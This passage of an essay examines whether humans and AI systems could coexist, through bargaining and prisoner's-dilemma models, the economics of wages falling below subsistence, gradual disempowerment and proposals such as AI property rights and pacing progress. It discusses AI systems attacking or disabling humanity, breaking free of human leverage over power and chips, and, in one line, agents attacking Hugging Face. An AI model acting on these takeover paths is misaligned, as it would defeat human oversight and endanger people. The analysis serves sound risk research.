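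Even a correct account of the causes of war would not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. The worked examples can show which changes make a deal harder to find, but not how likely a war between humans and AI systems is, because nobody has measured *p*, *a* or *h*.

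The model is least useful when one side is far stronger. Goldstein excludes that case and remarks that strategic theories of conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills. If the AI side were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, its war value would be all the disputed resources, and humans would have nothing to offer in exchange for peace. If it would lose the equivalent of 2% of those resources by fighting, humans could hope to keep at most 2%. That might be plenty if the dispute were over the solar system's resources, but if it were over the Earth's farmland, most people would starve under a deal that counts as peaceful in the model.

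## What would lasting coexistence require?

Even at peace with AI systems, people would die if they couldn't afford food. For coexistence to last, people would also need a claim on food, land and energy that doesn't depend on their work being useful, and a way to enforce that claim once AI systems can manage without people. Most proposals for securing such a claim work only while AI systems still depend on people.

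### The cost of keeping a worker alive

Biological needs set a minimum cost for human labour. Suppose that food, water and shelter cost $5 a day, and that a machine does the same work as a person for $0.10 an hour. No employer would pay the person more than the machine costs, so ten hours of work would earn at most $1, and even 24 hours would earn only $2.40. The machine would have to cost at least $0.50 an hour for ten hours' pay to cover the person's daily needs.

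Barnett (2025), in the Epoch AI article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why this floor used to hold. In an economy where only humans work, wages below subsistence cause starvation, which makes labour scarcer and pushes wages back up. If machines can do every job, their running costs set the floor instead, and these could be far lower than a human's cost of living.

His argument uses a standard economic formula, in which a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces:

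wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is the number of workers, human or machine, K is equipment such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1 and show how much each input matters. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and a tenfold increase in equipment would cut wages by 87%. If equipment also grew a thousandfold, wages would halve, because the amount of land would not grow. Better technology could offset either fall.

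On these numbers, a shortage of land would take a long time to starve anyone. To push wages from $100 a day to $5 with no improvement in technology, the number of workers and the amount of equipment would both have to grow by a factor of about ten trillion, which would take 72 years if they doubled every 20 months. A shortage of equipment could lower wages much faster. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100.

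Machine work is getting cheaper quickly in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $10 an hour would cost $0.10 in under two years. Physical work such as plumbing may not follow the same trend. Near-term forecasts are also much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI.

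### What comparative advantage guarantees

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that two producers both gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

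This depends on computing power being scarce, as it is now. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most capable AI agents at once. If those agents worked around the clock, they would work about 4 to 20% as many hours as the world's 3.6 billion workers do at 40 hours a week. But the same chips could run billions of agents that use smaller, more efficient models.

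Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about what an hour of machine time will cost. If every machine is busy with valuable work, hiring one will be expensive, and a person can charge nearly as much for the same job. If machines are so plentiful that an hour costs little more than electricity and wear, the person gets $0.10. Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade in both cases, but as Barnett points out, the gains may be too small to buy enough food. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay, adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets the profits. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, objects that Smith's model relies on simplifications that don't hold when AI is very capable.

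Smith himself raises the best counterexample, horses. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but their numbers collapsed because people had better uses for the urban land and human effort that horses required. He thinks the equivalent resource for humans and AI is energy.

The same thing could happen with land. By the earlier estimates, the land that feeds one person on modern wheat could power about two and a half accelerators. If each accelerator did one worker's job 24 hours a day at $0.10 an hour, together they would do $6 of work a day, while the person could do $1. The accelerators' owner could outbid the person for the land as long as the chips, panels and upkeep cost less than $5 a day.

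Smith expects most governments to prevent this by taxing AI owners or limiting the resources they use. When he republished the essay two years later, he said readers could take it as an argument for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

### Income without wages

People don't have to live on wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people can also earn income from investments. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Barnett's earlier article also mentions welfare and charity as sources of income.

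The payments look affordable. Covering the $4-a-day gap in the subsistence example for 8.2 billion people would cost about $12 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the world economy produces now. If automation made the economy ten times as large, the share would fall to about 1%. But these figures assume that $5 still buys a day's food and shelter. If demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, the payments would have to rise too.

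Reserving the resources themselves would avoid that problem. At the earlier figure of 270 square metres per person, growing enough wheat for everyone would take 2.2 million square kilometres, or about 1.5% of the world's land. A real reserve would need to be several times larger to allow for a varied diet and bad harvests, and to include energy for fertiliser, water and transport.

Shares, welfare payments and reserved land are legal rights, and they are worth something only if institutions keep honouring them. Barnett says we should not rule out humans losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

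### Losing influence without a fight

Institutions might stop honouring those rights without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%.

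People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because a state that lets its workforce starve will eventually collapse. If AI does the work, this unintended influence disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, since people without jobs cannot strike.

None of this requires an AI system to rebel or disobey. A company that insists on slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some necessities.

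The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can act more independently of their people. These states are better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would starve. Kuwait, for example, has given its citizens free health care and subsidised fuel. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and a fully automated state would not have that check.

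*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path that ends with people unable to afford basic needs. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on the state for this. If the state supports its citizens by taxing AI companies, it no longer needs the citizens for revenue, even though they depend on it for everything. A basic income could feed everyone for decades and still leave them with no way to object if it stopped.

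Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out how people would react. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements, countermovements and conflict, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

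Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. That would make resistance harder but not impossible, so Jedlička is right that the decline isn't inevitable. Resistance would be most effective early. A strike by power workers could stop most AI systems today, but it couldn't stop self-sufficient ones. However, the conflict Jedlička expects could include the kind of preventive attack that the bargaining model predicts when one side is losing power.

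### Industries that need no people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who went on to start a health-care company, thinks this process would probably kill everyone. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he predicts that companies will gradually automate a set of industries that can sustain an economy without humans. People would no longer be needed as workers or customers, and the industries would pollute or use up what humans need to live. In an earlier post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

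Critch gives a 35% chance that humanity will go extinct after losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems, and a further 50% chance that it will do so through this slower process, for a total of 85% by 2050. These are personal estimates, and the 50% depends on industry becoming self-sustaining much sooner than sceptics such as Lee expect.

One commenter on Critch's post doubted that the slow process would ever finish, because technology advanced enough to run such an economy could be used to kill everyone much faster. Critch replied that the 35% includes extinction after a loss of control, even if automated industry causes the deaths. This clarifies what the figure covers but doesn't explain why the slow process is so likely to lead to extinction if people keep control of their AI systems.

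Companies whose AI systems faithfully served their shareholders could still poison the air those shareholders breathe, because most of the harm from each company's pollution falls on other people. Suppose a factory makes $10 for its owners, and its pollution costs them $1 and everyone else $999. The owners gain $9 by running it. If a thousand factories do the same, each group of owners gains $10 from its own factory and loses $1,000 to pollution from all of them. Governments can stop this with taxes and bans, but only if they still have power over the factories.

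One reader thought preventing extinction would have plenty of political support, because most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The difficulty would be getting them to agree that it was happening and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. This is a good reason to think 50% is too high, though it assumes that those people still have power when they reach agreement.

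Critch proposes strengthening industries that look after people, such as health care, so that they can lobby on humanity's behalf. When a reader asked how these industries would keep their political influence without economic or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. The proposal therefore depends on people still having money to spend on health care. It would help before AI became self-sufficient, but do little for people who had already lost their income.

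### Property and contracts for AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start with a game in which humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack or to leave the other alone. For humans, attacking means switching off or retraining the AI. For the AI, it means permanently disabling humanity. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff:

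| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

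Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems own property and make contracts that courts enforce, so that each side has something to gain from future trade. In this game, trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to the AI to outweigh the temptation to attack. If the AI valued each year's gains at 0.9 times the previous year's, just over 200 a year would be enough, because 200 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2,000. An AI that expected a competitor to replace it soon, and so used 0.7 instead, would need more than 600 a year.

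A later extension of the game varies how much the two sides depend on each other. With moderate dependence, the AI gets 4,000 by attacking passive humans and 3,500 from peace, so it still attacks. With deep dependence, the payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 500, 500 | 2,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 |

Now each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. Holding back is the better choice for the AI if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds, and for humans if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%. But if each side expects the other to attack, both still attack.

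Other versions replace humanity with a single AI company or a government, but the extension leaves games with three or more players for later work. More players could make trust harder. Suppose the AI faces several governments, each with an independent 10% chance of attacking, and an attack by any one of them would be as bad for the AI as an attack by all. With ten governments, the chance that at least one attacks is 65%, and the AI should hold back, but adding an eleventh raises the chance to 69%, which is enough that the AI should attack.

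Peace in the second table depends on the AI losing something by destroying humanity, and a self-sufficient AI would lose much less. If attacking passive humans were again worth 5,000 to it, attacking would be its best choice whatever humans did. Trade could still prevent this if humans offered something the AI could not easily provide for itself. But in the subsistence example, a person's daily work saves the AI only $1, and the land that feeds that person may be worth more. Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems that are neither much weaker than humans nor vastly stronger.

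The proposal also has a drawback for people who live on wages. Smith's optimism depends on humans owning the AI systems and collecting the profits, and he worries that AI will successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. AI systems with property rights could buy power stations, farmland and robot factories, and so become self-sufficient sooner. Limiting how much land and energy they could own would reduce this danger but also leave them with less to lose from a war.

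### A mathematical model of coexistence

Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (April 2026) also relies on mutual benefit. He uses equations to model the physical, psychological and social relations between humans and AI systems. In his model, each side benefits the other, conflict reduces those benefits, and governance keeps the relationship in balance. He proves that, under certain assumptions, the system approaches the same state of coexistence from any starting point.

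In Chakraborty's simulations, well-governed cooperation scored high on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination by either side. With too little or too much governance, outcomes included domination, arrangements that locked in only weak benefits, and restrictions that stifled development. He concludes that people should be able to challenge and reverse decisions about AI, and that the gains should be shared fairly.

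The result assumes that each side keeps needing the other, which is the assumption most in doubt. A self-sufficient AI might want nothing that humans supply. Governance is a term in the equations, so it works automatically, while real governments need money, staff and power to enforce their rules. The simulations are also deterministic, so the same starting conditions always lead to the same result. They can show how mutual benefit and regulation could reinforce each other, but not that either would last.

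### Keeping humans essential

Governments could try to keep AI systems from becoming self-sufficient by requiring that people keep doing some of the jobs those systems depend on. If people kept control of a few products that are very hard to make, such as the mirrors in chipmaking machines, AI systems would still depend on people even if robots did nearly everything else.

Cutting off electricity would give people leverage over an AI system faster than cutting off its supply of new chips, because most data centres stop within days of losing the grid, while chips take years to wear out. But solar panels and batteries are much easier to obtain than a chip factory, so an AI system could stop depending on the grid sooner than it could stop depending on people for chips.

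A small essential workforce would be cheap to maintain but easy to bribe or coerce, and it would give AI systems little reason to keep anyone else alive. Spreading the essential jobs among millions of people in many countries would be safer, but it would cost more and give every company and government a stronger incentive to cheat. Either way, people would lose their leverage once someone built a supply chain that runs without them.

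### Territory, votes and better measurement

To make war less likely, Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a clear border to respect. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list of the retaliation that each act of war would bring. For each human city, the list might name a particular computing cluster that humans would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city.

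Separate territory would be of little use to today's AI systems, because a data centre in Antarctica would still rely on people to ship in fuel and chips. Self-sufficient AI systems could use such territory, but they would stay within its borders only if they didn't need to expand, or if humans could still deter them from crossing.

Moving machine industry into space has the same drawback. AI systems could operate there permanently only once they were self-sufficient, and nobody could then cut off their supplies. People would have to rely on the systems remaining uninterested in Earth.

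Goldstein also proposes making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or giving them a democratic state of their own. He cites research that democracies almost never fight one another. One common explanation is that voters don't want to pay for wars or die in them. This explanation may not apply to software with backups, especially if it no longer needs human workers.

Voting would also be difficult because an operator can copy an AI system. If every agent had a vote, the 171 million in Epoch AI's upper estimate would outnumber the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in the 2024 presidential election. A constitution could instead give AI systems a fixed number of seats. That might work once they became self-sufficient, but only if they accepted a limit they had the power to ignore.

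Goldstein suggests making it harder for AI systems to unite against humans by building them with many different designs and giving them strong ties to existing countries. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared one design. Diversity could still help once AI systems can sustain themselves without humans, if some of them sided with humans, but rival AI systems might also fight each other over the same land and energy.

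Better measurement would help at every stage. Goldstein recommends tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. These would help both sides make similar estimates of who would win. But measurement can't solve the problem of trust. If a reliable test showed that AI systems would be independent in two years, humans would have a stronger reason to attack now.

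### Limiting the pace

To address that problem, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI abilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. As in the earlier example of a gradual power shift, slower growth can avoid a war and still leave people with no bargaining power. A cap on the abilities themselves could preserve that power if it kept AI systems below the level they need to become self-sufficient.

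Some AI companies have begun to call for a slower pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Axios reported that month on Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI might kill off humanity. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

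Slower AI progress would give governments time to pass laws on land, energy and ownership while people still had leverage. It might not delay AI self-sufficiency by much, because that also depends on robots and factories. Even if companies stopped improving their models, they could use the existing ones to keep automating mines, power stations and chip plants. To keep AI systems dependent on people, governments would have to limit that automation too. Once AI systems were self-sufficient, people could no longer enforce a limit by cutting off chips or repairs. The limit would then hold only if the AI systems chose to keep it or people had some other way to compel them.
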